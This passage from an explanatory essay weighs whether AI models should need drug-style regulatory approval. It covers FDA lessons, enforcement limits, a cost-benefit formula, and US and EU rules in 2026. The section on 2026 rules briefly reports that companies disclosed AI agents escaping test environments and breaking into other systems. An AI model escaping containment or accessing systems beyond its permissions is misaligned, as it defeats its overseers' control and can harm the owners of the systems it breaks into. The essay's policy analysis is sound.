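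Supporters can reply that drug regulators never had complete knowledge either. The lawyer Andrew Tutt compares complex drugs with opaque algorithms, and the FDA has approved many drugs whose rare harms appeared only later. Tests are still worth requiring if they find some serious problems, as OpenAI's did. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a US research group that favours stronger regulation, adds that the approval process also creates knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

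These replies work best for harms that society can survive and learn from. The withdrawal of RotaShield protected later infants, but an AI catastrophe may leave no opportunity to apply what was learned. AI Now itself says that identifying all the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance may be intractable, and suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for such models.

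A regulator would have to define what its approval of an AI model covers. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but AI developers and their customers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions, and any of these changes can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that this also makes evidence harder to combine, because an incident with one version may be weak evidence about another. Requiring a new approval for every change would make it hard for developers to fix faults quickly, but if no change required one, a company could win approval for a safe version and then sell a different one.

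AI Now proposes regulating particular uses, where it is easier to test whether a product is safe and works. Utah's pilots suggest this is feasible. Nolla's agreement covers one company, one product and a short list of creams, and changes to the protocol require signatures. No such list exists for a chatbot that people use for everything from homework to medical advice. AI Now would at least require developers of general-purpose models to document them, including their training data, so that companies building on them can test their own products properly.

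Carpenter and Ezell describe economic models in which a company runs more tests because a regulator demands more evidence than the company would. A company with several drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, because it will need the same regulator's approval again. AI Now argues that fines are a poor substitute for requiring approval, because rich technology companies can treat them as a cost of doing business, and that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale. Rofecoxib, for example, stayed on the market for nearly four years after the VIGOR trial's results appeared.

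Opponents of licensing can cite GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved without needing a regulator to order it. They also argue that companies' own rules and the threat of lawsuits can control the risks. These incentives matter, but they are weakest for harms that would fall mostly on people with no connection to the company, or that would be too large for any company to pay for. They can also work alongside a requirement for approval, as they do for drugs. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's report suggest that even a company that invests heavily in safety may have less evidence than it needs.

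AI Now also points out that the FDA requires evidence that a drug works, and that no one can weigh a product's risks sensibly without knowing its benefits. Debates about catastrophe tend to neglect this point. An approval system for AI would need evidence of both risks and benefits.

**Could a regulator see what developers do?** Drugs are hard to test in secret because a trial needs hospitals, doctors and an ethics committee. An AI company can test a model privately and show a regulator only some of the results. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the regulator might also see the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that a small laboratory had built a model. They count enforcement among the greatest obstacles to regulating model releases.

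Even drug regulators have trouble getting companies to finish studies after approval. By 2013, companies had completed 26 of 85 studies they had promised to carry out on new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Bank regulators see much more of what banks do, but US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to do so.

Training the largest models takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres could notice and report it. A few rich companies build most of these models, and a few companies are much easier to supervise than thousands. Supervision would become harder if the cost of training dangerous models fell, or if developers moved to countries with looser rules. The history of drug regulation offers some hope that those countries would tighten their rules. European drug rules were once laxer than American ones, but Europe became stricter instead of the United States becoming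 laxer.

Two American critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, call AI licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now concedes that the FDA's requirements reduce competition and that regulators can become too close to an industry whose fees pay for their work.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. If a review delays a model for d months, and the model would have been worth B a month more than the one it replaces, the delay costs d × B. If the review has a probability p of preventing a harm of size H, it is worthwhile when

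p × H > d × B

Suppose the new model is worth an extra $1 billion a month and the review delays its release by three months, at a cost of $3 billion. If the review has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a disaster, it is worth that cost only if the disaster would cost more than $300 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the disaster would have to cost more than $3 trillion. People who think that AI could kill millions will find the review cheap even at the lower probability, while those who expect only ordinary software faults will find it far too expensive. No trial has measured this probability, so the calculation can't settle their disagreement.

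Delay is also a bigger burden for AI than for drugs. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch its successor in October, so a three-month review would have outlasted the gap between them. Delay could also increase risk if the new model is safer than the old one, as Mythos 5.1 appeared to be in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A regulator could use short reviews for small changes and longer ones for models with dangerous new abilities, but it would have to be able to distinguish between them.

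The premises are much stronger for an AI system with one medical task than for a general-purpose model. For the most advanced general models, the argument depends on the possible harm being large enough to outweigh poor tests and uncertain enforcement. That is a respectable reason for caution, but it differs from the usual case for drug approval, where a regulator relies on large trials and well-understood risks.

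### Rules in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, used the phrase "just like an FDA drug" when discussing how to vet AI models. But the executive order that followed in June relied on voluntary review. This is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the government can't refuse permission. A voluntary system can still give officials experience of testing and show which developers cooperate, but it is least likely to reach a developer that expects to do badly.

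The European Union has stronger powers, but it does not license general-purpose models before release, so a company can release one first and be investigated afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

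The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on the market but not against a dangerous test of an unreleased one. Drug law, by contrast, requires a company to get permission before it gives the first volunteer a dose.

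Drug regulation also began with weaker powers. A 1906 US law let the government inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but not require approval beforehand. Congress added that power in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, each time after a crisis. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules for AI could similarly teach regulators what to measure. They also recognise that learning this way is dangerous, because the first severe AI disaster might be hard to recover from.
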